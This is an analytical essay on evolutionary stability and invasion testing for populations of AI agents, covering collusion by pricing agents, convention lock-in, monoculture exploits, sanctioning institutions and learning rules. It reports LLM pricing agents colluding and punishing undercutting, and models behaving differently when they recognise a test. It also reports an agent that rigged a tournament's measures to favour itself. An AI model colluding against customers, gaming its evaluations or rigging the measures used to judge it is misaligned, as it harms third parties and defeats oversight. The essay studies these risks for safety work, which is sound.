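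No rival can invade alone, because it earns nothing when it meets its own copies. Two compatible rivals in equal numbers average 1/2 among themselves, and three average 2/3, both less than the 3/4 that residents earn from rivals. Four rivals that are all compatible with each other average 3/4, which removes the residents' advantage, and five average 4/5. An invader that randomises among the five policies can therefore spread. The tester has to search for such groups to find out whether the resident is an ESS. If residents earned 9/10 from rivals, it would take ten compatible rivals to remove their advantage, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten policies out of a hundred.

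Checking whether a given policy is an ESS is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of policies grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, proved that this remains true even in games where both players always receive the same payoff. Deciding whether a game has any ESS appears to be harder still. Etessami and Lochbihler narrowed down the exact complexity of this problem, and Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, then proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class have two layers, which here are finding a policy and showing that no invader succeeds against it. Conitzer adds that games in practice may have extra structure that makes them easier.

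These results are less of an obstacle to a release test than they seem, because a vendor has a particular policy to check and doesn't need to know whether some other policy would be stable. The difficulty in checking that policy comes from ties, where another policy earns as much from residents as they earn from each other. If residents earn strictly more from each other than every policy on the list earns from them, the resident is an ESS among those policies and all their mixtures. Checking this takes only one comparison per policy.

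When there are ties, the stricter standard of Ghatak and colleagues, which requires the resident to withstand several invaders at once, is easier to check. If the resident doesn't randomise, the check only involves comparing single payoffs. Each policy that ties against residents must earn less against its own copies than residents earn against it. Against every other policy on the list, it must earn no more than residents do. With a hundred policies, this takes about 10,000 comparisons. A resident that passes is also an ESS, although some ESSs fail.

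The resident in the example fails immediately, because a rival earns 1 from a compatible rival, against which the resident earns only 3/4. A simulation could still miss this if it always introduced two invaders in equal numbers. With two compatible rivals at 2.5% of the population each, both earn less than the residents. With one at 1% and the other at 4%, the rarer one earns 0.99, more than the residents' 0.9875. The simulation should therefore introduce pairs of invaders at unequal shares.

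The vendor should repeat all of these tests with occasional mistakes in the agents' moves. Mistakes turn many exact ties into small leads, which makes stability easier to compute, but small leads take more games to measure.

A more serious limit is that results for the invaders on a list may not predict results for others. In the auctions, when all three bidders offer 30%, they earn 51.5 each, and one that switches to 50% earns 44.2. Wellman and colleagues estimated from these figures that a bidder offering 40% would earn 47.85, leaving the residents a lead of 3.65. When they simulated that bidder, it earned 50.48, so the lead was only about 1. These bidding policies differ in a single number, while language-model agents can differ in every word of their prompts. Passing the test is therefore evidence of resistance to the invaders on the list and, more weakly, to those that a similar search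 would have found.

### Should developers test properties instead?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against basing evaluations on simulated cooperation problems. Simple games reveal little about complex situations, and in complex games it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. A language model's choices depend heavily on how the game is worded, and its training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The model may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case its cooperation would not be evidence that more capable agents will cooperate. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

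Tilli proposes measuring the properties that lead to cooperation or conflict, one at a time. These include spite, keeping commitments, punishing those who break norms, and exploitability, which is how easily others can take advantage of the agent. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions between agents, and separately how strongly a given agent has it. They could measure each property with many different tasks, including some that a model would be less likely to recognise as tests.

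Most of these criticisms are valid for experiments that use the prisoner's dilemma, but an invasion test doesn't have to use that game. The calculations need only payoffs, which a vendor could get from realistic purchasing tasks with the agent's actual tools. Willis and colleagues' method also reduces the problem of models recognising a test, because a strategy written as a program runs the same way whether or not it is being tested. But this works only for agents that commit to a program, and the model could still recognise a test while writing the program.

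An agent's own properties also don't determine whether a rival can spread, because that depends on the rival and the rules of the game. Readiness to retaliate protects cooperation between two players but can make it collapse in a group of 64. Exploitability is hard to measure without agents that try to exploit, so a good measure would already include part of an invasion test.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's essay accepts that simulations may be "valuable complements", because they can show whether agents with certain properties interact as expected. A vendor could measure how often its agent forgives a defection across hundreds of varied tasks, and use invasion games to find out how much forgiveness is safe. For generous tit-for-tat in the donation game, the limit was two thirds of defections.

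## Is a population that resists invasion a safe one?

A policy that resists invasion may still not be worth keeping, because an invasion test only shows whether a rival policy would spread. When a stable policy is wasteful for the agents themselves, as with defection in the one-shot donation game or the mix of hawks and doves, the waste is visible in their payoffs. Harm is harder to detect when the agents do well and the damage falls on people outside the game.

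If a safe population is one that does little harm to its members or anyone else, stability and safety can occur in any combination.

| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Resists invasion** | Purchasing agents that cooperate, retaliate against cheats and affect nobody else | Pricing agents that keep prices high and punish undercutting |
| **Can be invaded** | Agents that always cooperate, in a firm that decides which agents it runs | Pricing agents that keep prices high and ignore undercutting |

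### Collusion that keeps out competitors

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and seller i's share of the potential customers is

qᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. If each seller sets its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per potential customer. If they price like a monopolist, both charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337.

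A seller undercutting a high-priced partner does best by charging 1.66, which earns it 0.412 and leaves its partner with 0.201. If the partner never responds, the undercutter's invasion fitness is about +0.07, so undercutters spread. If the partner responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the undercutter gains only once and earns 0.223 in every later round, so its invasion fitness in a long game is about −0.11. High-priced agents that punish undercutting therefore keep undercutters out, just as tit-for-tat keeps out defectors.

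This comparison leaves out customers. By the standard measure for this model, their benefit falls from 0.715 to 0.327 when prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92. They lose 0.39, while the two sellers together gain 0.23. The undercutter counts as an exploitative invader even though it is the policy customers would want to see spread.

*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) explains why software suits this arrangement, and finds collusion "inevitable" in its model. An algorithm reacts quickly to a rival's price, and a firm that has installed one is committed to it until the next update.

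Experiments have produced both kinds of high pricing. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of neural-network agents in this market for 50,000 rounds, after which they captured, on average, about 30% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Frick then froze the agents and made one undercut the other for a single round. In 36% of the tests, undercutting didn't pay because the other agent had learned to punish it. In the rest it did pay, so those high prices were harmful but open to invasion. The gains were typically hundredths of a percent, though an invader that undercut in every round could gain more.

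Agents that run on language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and let pairs of them set prices for 300 rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and with one of them profits came close to a monopolist's. The agents answered price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly.

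*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* by Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) comes closest to an invasion test of collusion. They trained 1,000 pricing policies and sorted them by how well each colluded with its training partner and how it fared against an opponent that exploited it as fully as possible. Firms then chose among ten combinations of policy type and learning speed, and played against policies they had not trained with. When both firms had costs of 1, neither could gain by abandoning a collusive policy that adapted quickly, which satisfies the equilibrium condition for an ESS. Together the two firms captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition.

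The result depends on the firms' costs. When one firm's cost fell to 0.8, collusion no longer persisted, because that firm did better by competing. When both costs were 0.8, the only equilibrium in which both firms chose a single policy was less collusive. However, policies that had trained together could capture more than 80% of the extra profit, which is worrying if one vendor supplies both sellers.

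*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that, outside the laboratory, margins in German petrol markets with two local competitors rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't change where a station had no local rival. The size of the danger in other markets is disputed. Xu and Zhao, in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that algorithms collude because they haven't learned enough, and that only strict Nash equilibria survive in the long run. This may not be the whole explanation, since the agents behind Frick's 36% figure had learned to punish.

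Collusion that can't last may still do harm if it keeps recurring. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two simulated firms maximise only their current profit and never punish each other. Prices still rise to collusive levels from time to time, before price-cutting brings them down again.

Stable collusion can also be invaded indirectly. Agents that keep prices high but never punish undercutting earn the same as the punishers around them, so they can spread by random drift. In the market above, undercutters can invade once these non-punishers exceed about 61% of the population. Drift of this kind worries developers of cooperative agents, but an antitrust authority would welcome it here because it makes collusion easier to break.

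### Conventions that lock in

A convention that earns the agents the maximum score can also harm third parties. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings.

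Whichever word the residents use, a rare agent that prefers the other one loses 50 per meeting while residents gain 100. Both conventions are therefore ESSs, each with an invasion barrier of 50%. The payoffs don't make either convention more likely, but the models' behaviour did. With GPT-4o agents and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 59.9% in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. A developer who tested ten agents would have seen them settle on "White" in more than a quarter of runs.

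Across four models and 11 word pairs, groups sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and could also reverse an existing one. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Flint and colleagues don't claim that any of these outcomes is better than another, and a group's departure from its members' preferences is not the same as misalignment with human values. But if recruitment agents at different firms had to agree on which kind of applicant to contact first, every agent could earn the maximum while the whole market disadvantaged the same people, and any agent that deviated would do worse.

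De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how a population gets stuck. One randomly chosen agent at a time sees what all the others support and picks one of two opinions. Let m be the population's lean, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent picked the first was close to

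P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h measures their own bias. Two opposite states can both persist if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 this limit is 0.27. An agent with a bias of 0.2 picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 6% of the time once the group has settled on the opposite opinion. By the paper's equations, about 20 stubborn agents could push 50 such agents from one state to the other, and the 50 would stay there after the stubborn agents left.

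The experiments showed the same pattern. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B and had them debate whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. The population moved away from the position it usually adopted and didn't return when the 35 left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, it returned to supporting renewables even after facing 225 stubborn agents. Lock-in was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. "Misaligned" again means contrary to the agents' own preference, so a population could also get stuck on a position that most people think is right.

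No owner copied a successful policy in either experiment. Every agent kept the same rule for choosing, and only the majority it was responding to changed. A developer could therefore confirm that no rival policy had entered the population and still miss that the population's behaviour had reversed. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the reversal either, because each agent returns to its own preference when no others are present.

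### Many copies of one flaw

Suppose 100,000 agents choose between two equally good payment protocols. When two agents interact, each earns 1 if they chose the same protocol and nothing otherwise. If all of them choose the first, they earn as much as possible, and no agent would gain by switching. But an attacker who finds a flaw in that protocol can use it against every agent.

*The Clone Game*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves a general version of this separation. A population can have the highest possible welfare, no profitable deviations and no regret (meaning that no agent would have earned more by sticking to some other action) while a single attack succeeds against all of it. The paper measures this exposure by strategic collision. If an exploit works against only one policy, and the policies have shares x₁, x₂ and so on, an exploit found against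 one randomly chosen agent works against another with probability

x₁² + x₂² + …

This is 1 in a uniform population and 0.1 when ten policies have equal shares.

The paper proposes ecological stability as a stricter goal that accounts for this exposure as well as regret and profitable deviations. Its learning method gives agents a bonus for choosing rare actions. In six simple games, the method cut the average success rate of attacks from 61.3% to 47.2% and kept 94% of the welfare that a standard method achieved. How much welfare is lost depends on the game, though. In the payment example, the same sum of squares gives both the average payoff and the exposure, so halving the exposure also halves the payoff.

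Identical agents can do badly even without an attacker. If two agents each pick one of two servers and earn 1 only when they pick different ones, identical agents that randomise earn at most 0.5 on average, by picking each server with equal probability. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) shows that agents with shared parameters stay alike as they learn by gradient descent, often in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that language models act alike by default and coordinate extremely well, but are worse than humans at staying different when that would earn them more.

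Whether a mixed population gives up resistance to exploiters in return for resistance to a shared flaw depends on how its policies recognise a cooperative partner. Suppose ten vendors have equal shares, and their agents all play some version of tit-for-tat in the ten-round donation game. One vendor's version has a flaw that makes it cooperate with defectors. A defector earns 30 from that version and 3 from each of the others, an average of 5.7, far below the residents' 20. If every agent had the flaw, the defector would earn 30 and spread, so in this case the mixture is better at resisting both exploiters and a shared flaw.

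If each vendor's agents cooperate only with copies of themselves, the trade-off is severe. In the one-shot donation game, ten such groups cooperate in a tenth of their meetings, and average earnings fall from 2 to 0.2.

Variety also has to be maintained, because policies that do equally well drift in frequency until one takes over, unless something favours the rare ones. The strictest form of evolutionary stability even works against variety, because only a resident that doesn't randomise can resist several invaders at once. Ten brands of agent may also amount to one policy if they all run on the same model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that agreement between such agents is weak evidence that they are right. If three reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time, all three miss it in one case in a thousand when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when they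 share the same blind spot.

### Safe policies that would lose in open competition

In the one-shot donation game, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 against another cooperator, while a defector earns 3 against a cooperator. Cooperators would therefore disappear in open competition. They can persist if one firm runs all the agents and keeps the cooperators, as breeders keep gentle dogs, or if an institution changes what defectors earn.

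Liability is one way to keep defectors out of a population of cooperators. If a court catches a defector with probability p and makes its owner pay F, the defector earns 3 − pF on average among cooperators. Cooperators keep it out when pF is greater than 1. If F equals the benefit that the partner missed, which is 3, the court has to catch more than a third of defections.

A market can instead exclude defectors. If it catches each defection with probability p and bars the agent for w rounds, a defector averages 3/(1 + pw) per round, which is less than 2 when pw is greater than 1/2. At a 5% detection rate, the ban has to last more than ten rounds. But the ban has no effect if the agent can return at once under a new name, so exclusion depends on identity checks.

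Honest agents make mistakes, which is a reason not to ban agents permanently for a first offence. With a 1% error rate and a 20% detection rate, such a ban would remove about 63% of honest agents within 500 meetings. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) recommends graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated violations. It argues that agents which plan ahead will avoid accumulating penalties even when the first one is light.

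Institutions can also destabilise harmful policies. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language-model firms that choose how much of several products to make and can collude by dividing those products between them. They ran each condition 90 times. Without any rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. A system that monitored the market and enforced published sanctions cut this to 5.6%. Writing a ban on collusion into the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement.

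When anyone can copy a model, as with published weights, protections that rely on choosing what gets copied fail. Liability and exclusion don't rely on that choice, so they can still work. A defector earns nothing if nobody deals with it, however many copies exist, and an owner who has to pay damages has little reason to copy it. Exclusion requires control over who can trade, and liability requires a known owner with enough money to pay.

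The reply is stronger when agents can avoid the institution and still enjoy its benefits. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes public goods experiments in which reasoning models often stayed out of a group with sanctions and free-rode, while some models without reasoning joined and cooperated. A marketplace can turn outsiders away, but assistants can overload a shared service without joining any institution, so the operator would have to limit each owner's requests directly. This fits the same review's finding that, in a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly punishment or a court.

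Someone also has to control the institution. The review mentions an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents set up a performance tournament and the losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

### What a safety claim needs besides stability

The first addition is a welfare condition that includes outsiders. In the pricing example, the combined benefit to sellers and customers falls by 0.16 when prices rise to the monopoly level. Customers lose 0.39, but the sellers' gain offsets more than half of that in the total. A safety claim should therefore set a separate limit on the harm to each affected group, as well as a minimum for the combined benefit.

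Somebody has to choose what counts as harm, and a stable policy can lock in a bad choice. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between an agent that seeks their approval and one that tries to minimise harm. The harm-minimising agent is less useful to its individual user, but people share their experiences and gradually learn what harm the approval-seeking agent does. Under certain assumptions about how readily people listen to each other, once adoption of the harm-minimising agent passes a critical level, it almost certainly takes over and the community doesn't switch back.

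This is good news only if the agent measures harm as the community does. It scores each action by a weighted sum of four kinds of harm: greed, ego, aggression and deceit. Suppose the agent gives weight only to deceit and the community cares only about aggression. The agent can then lower its score with every action while leaving aggression unchanged or increasing it. Lewis-Sandy also finds that a well-aligned agent can lock in harm that appears only after everyone has adopted it.

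A safety claim also needs a bound on the harm done by invasions that fail. Suppose that invaders make up a share ε of N agents and have a constant disadvantage of s. By the replicator equation, the total time that all the invaders spend in operation before they die out is

−N ln(1 − ε)/s.

If 5,000 of 100,000 agents are invaders and their disadvantage s is 0.1 per month, the invasion adds up to about 51,000 agent-months. At $20 of damage per agent per month, it costs about $1 million. If s is 0.01, it costs about $10 million. The resident policy resists invasion in both cases. An invasion that starts just below its barrier can last much longer, because the invaders' disadvantage there is close to zero.

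The calculation also assumes that damage builds up gradually. A single agent that deletes a hospital's records or publishes a firm's secrets does harm even if no other agent copies it. A bound therefore has to cover the worst thing one agent can do, for example by limiting what it may spend, delete or disclose without approval. These limits also apply to invaders that nobody thought to test.

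## Can a way of learning be evolutionarily stable?

An invasion test treats the resident policy as fixed, but many AI agents change theirs. A purchasing agent may rewrite its notes after every deal, and its developer may retrain it on last month's results. By the time other firms copy such an agent, it may have dropped the policy that made it successful. They still copy its learning rule, the procedure by which it changes its policy in response to experience. One could therefore apply the ESS conditions to learning rules. In the payoff table for residents and invaders, *a* becomes what an agent with the resident rule earns from another resident after both have had time to learn, and *c* becomes what an agent with a different rule earns from a resident.

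A learning rule that uses only past moves and payoffs is itself a policy for the repeated game, with a long memory. In *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, Dridi and Lehmann (2014) describe a general model of learning that includes tit-for-tat as a special case. García and van Veelen's theorem covers policies of any complexity, so no such learning rule can withstand every sequence of invaders, though it can still be stable against particular rivals.

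### Harley's rule

The idea goes back to *Learning the evolutionarily stable strategy* (1981), in which the biologist C. B. Harley argued that a stable learning rule must lead agents to play the ESS of the game they face, because otherwise a rule that did would earn more and invade.

Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, sets out the rule that Harley proposed. An agent keeps a running total Sᵢ for each action i and chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the sum. After every round, each total changes to

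(1 − μ)Sᵢ + μrᵢ + Pᵢ,

where μ is the rate of forgetting, rᵢ is a default level for that action, and Pᵢ is the payoff the action just earned, or zero if the agent did something else. Suppose an agent has totals of 6 and 4 for two actions, so it chooses the first 60% of the time. If the first action earns 2, with μ = 0.1 and both defaults at 1, the totals become 7.5 and 3.7, and the agent will choose it 67% of the time in the next round.

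This rule doesn't always lead to the ESS. Perepelitsa finds that in a game where one action is always better, all agents learn that action if the defaults are zero, but settle on a mixture if the defaults are positive. One example is the one-shot donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, with 2 added to every payoff to keep the totals positive. With μ = 0.1 and defaults of 1, Perepelitsa's equations imply that agents keep cooperating about 9% of the time. An agent that always defects gets 0.09 more per round than these agents, so it can invade. Hines and Bishop (1983), in *On learning and the evolutionarily stable strategy*, also found that learning can leave a population's average strategy well away from an ESS.

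Even a rule that reaches the ESS has no advantage over an agent that plays the ESS from the start, because that agent spends no rounds experimenting. Learning helps only if the best action changes from time to time. A deeper problem is that Harley's argument takes the partner's behaviour as given. When the same two agents meet repeatedly and both learn, each affects what the other learns, and an agent can gain by accepting a loss that teaches its partner to cooperate.

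### Learning from a mistake

*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) applies the ESS conditions to a population of learners and non-learners. Each agent has an aspiration, the payoff it is content with. If it earns less, it tends to switch from cooperating to defecting, or the reverse. After each round, its aspiration moves a fraction h of the way towards the payoff it just received, so an agent with h = 0 never learns. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

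Non-learners that are content with 2 keep defecting, and an agent with any other fixed aspiration does no better against them. But learners can escape mutual defection through a mistake. Suppose h is 0.1, agents always switch when disappointed, and two agents have defected for so long that both aspirations are 2. One then cooperates by accident and earns 0 while the other earns 5, so their aspirations move to 1.8 and 2.3. In the next round both defect and earn 2, which disappoints the agent that had earned 5. It switches to cooperating and earns 0 while its partner earns 5. Both aspirations are now slightly above 2, so when both agents defect in the next round, both are disappointed and switch to cooperating.

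With these payoffs, the escape works only if h is below about 0.18. An agent that learns faster lowers its aspiration so much after a bad round that mutual defection satisfies it again. Tanabe and Masuda found that, over a wide range of settings, uncooperative populations needed learning to evolve cooperation.

### Selfish and fair-minded learners

Two learners can also do badly together, even if each accepts only improvements. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of agents in a repeated donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each agent started with a random memory-one policy. At each learning step, one agent considered a slightly different policy, in which no probability changed by more than 0.1, and compared how its old and new policies would do against its partner's current policy. Learning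 ended when neither agent had accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

Under selfish learning, an agent accepts a new policy only if it raises the agent's own payoff. Under fairness-mediated team learning, an agent has two aims. When it pursues efficiency, it accepts a policy that raises the sum of both payoffs, and when it pursues fairness, it accepts one that narrows the gap between them. It chooses efficiency with probability

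exp(−Δ²/(2σ²)),

where Δ is the current gap and σ is its tolerance for inequality, which was 0.1 in this game. It always pursues efficiency when the payoffs are equal, but does so only 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 1% of the time when it is 0.3.

Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of 100,000 runs, and nearly all the other runs ended in mutual defection. With one fair-minded learner and one selfish learner, more than 99% of runs ended in cooperation.

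The reason is clearest when both agents start out always defecting. Two selfish learners keep defecting, because an agent that cooperates a little lowers its own payoff and gets nothing back. A fair-minded learner starts with equal payoffs of 0, so it tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates in 10% of rounds, it earns −0.1 and its partner earns 0.2. It then tries to reduce this gap of 0.3 by cooperating less with a partner that defects. Its response to a partner that cooperates can also change along the way, which doesn't lower its payoff as long as the partner never cooperates.

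Suppose the fair-minded learner arrives at a policy that cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects. Each time the selfish partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round. Cooperating is therefore the partner's best response. This holds whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one half here. Once the partner always cooperates, it earns 0.4 per round and the fair-minded learner earns 1.3. The fair-minded learner then closes this gap by cooperating more, until both earn 1.

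Neither aim is enough by itself. Learners that pursued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and their selfish partners exploited them in most runs. Learners that pursued only fairness earned as much as their partners, but both often earned little, because mutual defection also gives equal payoffs.

### Twenty steps or sixty

McAvoy and colleagues then treated the two learning rules as competing policies and put their payoffs into the replicator equation. The result depends on the learning horizon, which is the number of learning steps agents take before anyone compares their payoffs.

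| Learning horizon | What happens in the donation game |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 steps | Selfish learning takes over from any starting share |
| About 20 to 60 steps | Either rule can win, depending on the starting shares |
| More than about 60 steps | Fair-minded learning takes over from any starting share |

At short horizons, the choice of learning rule is a prisoner's dilemma. All agents would get higher payoffs if everyone were fair-minded, but a selfish learner does better by exploiting a partner that is still giving up some of its own payoff to teach it.

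At long horizons, selfish learners earn an average of about 0.06 when paired with each other, because 6% of these pairs earn 1 each and most of the others earn nothing. When at least one learner in a pair is fair-minded, both earn about 1. A rare fair-minded learner therefore earns about 0.94 more than the selfish residents. McAvoy and colleagues showed that fair-minded learners spread from a share of one in a thousand when payoffs are taken from after learning has finished.

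With these rounded payoffs, fair-minded learners reach half the population after about 8 units of time, but take another 109 to reach 99%. Selfish learners persist because, when they are rare, their partners teach them to cooperate. They then earn almost as much as everyone else, which makes the equilibrium condition close to a tie. Selfish learners fail the stability condition because they do badly when they meet each other.

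### Where selfish learning survives

McAvoy and colleagues ran the same comparison in other games. The percentages show how often a pair reached roughly the highest possible total payoff.

| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fair-minded | Outcome at long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | Over 99% | Fair-minded learning takes over |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 38% and 63% | 60% and 90% | Fair-minded learning takes over |
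| Snowdrift, constant cooperation best | 25% | 98% | Fair-minded learning takes over |
| Snowdrift, taking turns best | Over 99% | Over 99% | Nearly a tie |
| Hero game | Over 99% | Over 99% | Nearly a tie |

In the hero game, two players do best by choosing different actions, but one gets a better role than the other, earning 3 rather than 2 in one version. Two selfish learners usually settle into fixed roles and average 2.5 between them. A fair-minded learner gets its partner to take turns, so each earns 2.5. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so fair-minded learning gains no advantage from the fairer outcome. Over shorter horizons selfish learning wins, because fair-minded learners take longer to settle.

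Selfish learning can also lose to a more exploitative rule. McAvoy and colleagues designed a rule that tries to earn twice as much as its partner and, once it does, raises their total payoff. Against selfish learners it averaged 1.18 and they averaged 0.59. As a rare invader, it would out-earn selfish residents, who mostly meet each other, by about 1.12, compared with 0.94 for the fair-minded rule. So we can't conclude from the instability of selfish learning that a fairer rule will replace it. Fair-minded learners could probably keep this exploiter out, much as tit-for-tat keeps out extortioners, but this is a guess because the simulations compare only two rules at a time.

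Comparing two rules also misses indirect invasion. In a population of fair-minded learners, agents that always cooperate earn 1 like everyone else, so they can drift in. A selfish learner that meets an unconditional cooperator soon learns to defect and earns 2. If unconditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, a rare selfish learner averages about 1 + y, while the residents earn 1. Selfish learners can then spread until they meet each other too often.

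Fair-minded learning needs information that AI agents often lack. An agent has to know something about its partner's payoff to tell whether a change raises their total payoff or narrows the gap between their payoffs. A purchasing agent seldom knows how much a seller gains from a deal, and a seller that understates its profit could persuade a fair-minded buyer to pay more.

People don't seem to be purely selfish learners. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 28 people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against either a strongly extortionate program or a strongly generous one. The players would have earned the most money against either program by always cooperating. Cooperation rose from 31% to 85% over the game against the generous program but stayed at about a third against the extortionate one. A learner that refuses an unfair share gives up some income but makes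 extortion less profitable.

### Enforcing equal payoffs

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns to keep both payoffs equal whatever its partner does. Such policies are zero-determinant strategies, like extortion, but with a payoff ratio of one to one. If the two agents always earn the same, each earns half of the total. A selfish partner can then earn more only by raising the total, which makes its problem a cooperative one.

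The fairness-only learner got stuck in mutual defection because it checks only whether payoffs are equal now, and they are when both agents defect. An enforcer instead looks for a policy that would keep payoffs equal if its partner changed its behavior, so the partner can gain by cooperating.

The method also covers games in which the situation changes from round to round. In one example, a blue agent and a red agent see a coin that alternates between their colours. An agent benefits from taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. With a benefit of 4 and a harm of 8, two agents that take only their own colour average 2 each, and two that take everything average 0. If only one of them takes everything, it averages 3 and the other averages −1. These are the payoffs of the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, although neither colour of coin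 gives these payoffs by itself.

How fast a partner learns depends on the policy it faces. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which enforces equal payoffs. It also learned to cooperate with win-stay, lose-shift, but this could take much longer, and the win-stay agent's payoff could fall in the meantime. An owner who compared results early might therefore reject win-stay, lose-shift.

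### When a wrong model of the world wins

Agents also differ in what they can learn. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, ask when agents with a wrong model of the world can invade a population whose model is correct. In their framework, each agent adopts the belief that best fits its data, among those its model allows, and then takes the action that seems best given that belief. How far a model spreads depends on what its users actually earn.

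In their main example, two firms each decide how much to produce. Each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output, apart from random noise. Residents know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, and they produce 4 each and earn 16. Invaders are convinced that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5. They estimate the strength of demand from the prices they see and get 7.5 instead of 12, which makes their wrong model fit the average price exactly.

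Since invaders believe that extra output barely affects the price, they produce 6. A resident that meets one cuts its output to 3, so the invader earns 18 and has an invasion fitness of 2. If the noise is normally distributed, the invaders keep their advantage as they spread. Once every firm shares their error, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. All the firms would earn more with the correct model, but the error gives their customers more output at a lower price.

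The invaders succeed because residents recognise them and produce less. If residents can't tell invaders apart, they keep producing 4. The invaders then produce about 5.3 and earn 14.2, less than the residents' 16. He and Libgober prove that in settings like this, where agents also know how others behave, an invader that residents can't recognise never does strictly better than residents with the correct model.

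An invader may also need to learn in order to succeed. Suppose demand is 12 half of the time and 36 the other half, so residents average 80. An invader that always produced the same amount could average at most 72, even if residents cut their output in response. An invader that misjudges the effect of output but learns about demand from prices would produce 6 when demand is low and 18 when it is high, and average 90.

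An earlier version of the paper, He and Libgober's *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), considers firms that receive private forecasts of demand. Some invaders overestimate how closely their rivals' forecasts match their own. This error helps them if they meet residents and other invaders at random and have to learn how strongly output affects prices. It hurts them if they meet only each other or already know how strongly output affects prices.

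Agents with a wrong model can also do worse than others while they are rare and better once they are common, because they get different data and form different beliefs when they meet each other. He and Libgober call this stability reversal. It is a problem for invasion tests because the four numbers in the payoff table are no longer fixed. A vendor could test a few agents with a new learning rule, find that they do worse in every pairing, and still see them take over after a large release.

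### When owners compare results

For AI agents, owners and marketplaces set much of the learning horizon by deciding when to compare results. Suppose a fair-minded agent loses 0.5 a month for six months while it teaches its partner to cooperate, and then earns 1 a month. A selfish agent in the same market earns nothing throughout. The fair-minded agent is ahead from month 7 if the owner compares only the latest month's results, but not until month 10 if the owner compares total earnings. If every losing month carries a 20% chance that the owner replaces the agent, only 26% of fair-minded agents last the six months it takes to start earning.

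The 60 steps in the donation game are therefore probably too few for owners who count total earnings, because McAvoy and colleagues compared what agents were earning at a given step and left out earlier losses. Sixty steps would take 20 days for an agent that revises its notes after each of three daily deals, but five years for one that its developer retrains once a month.

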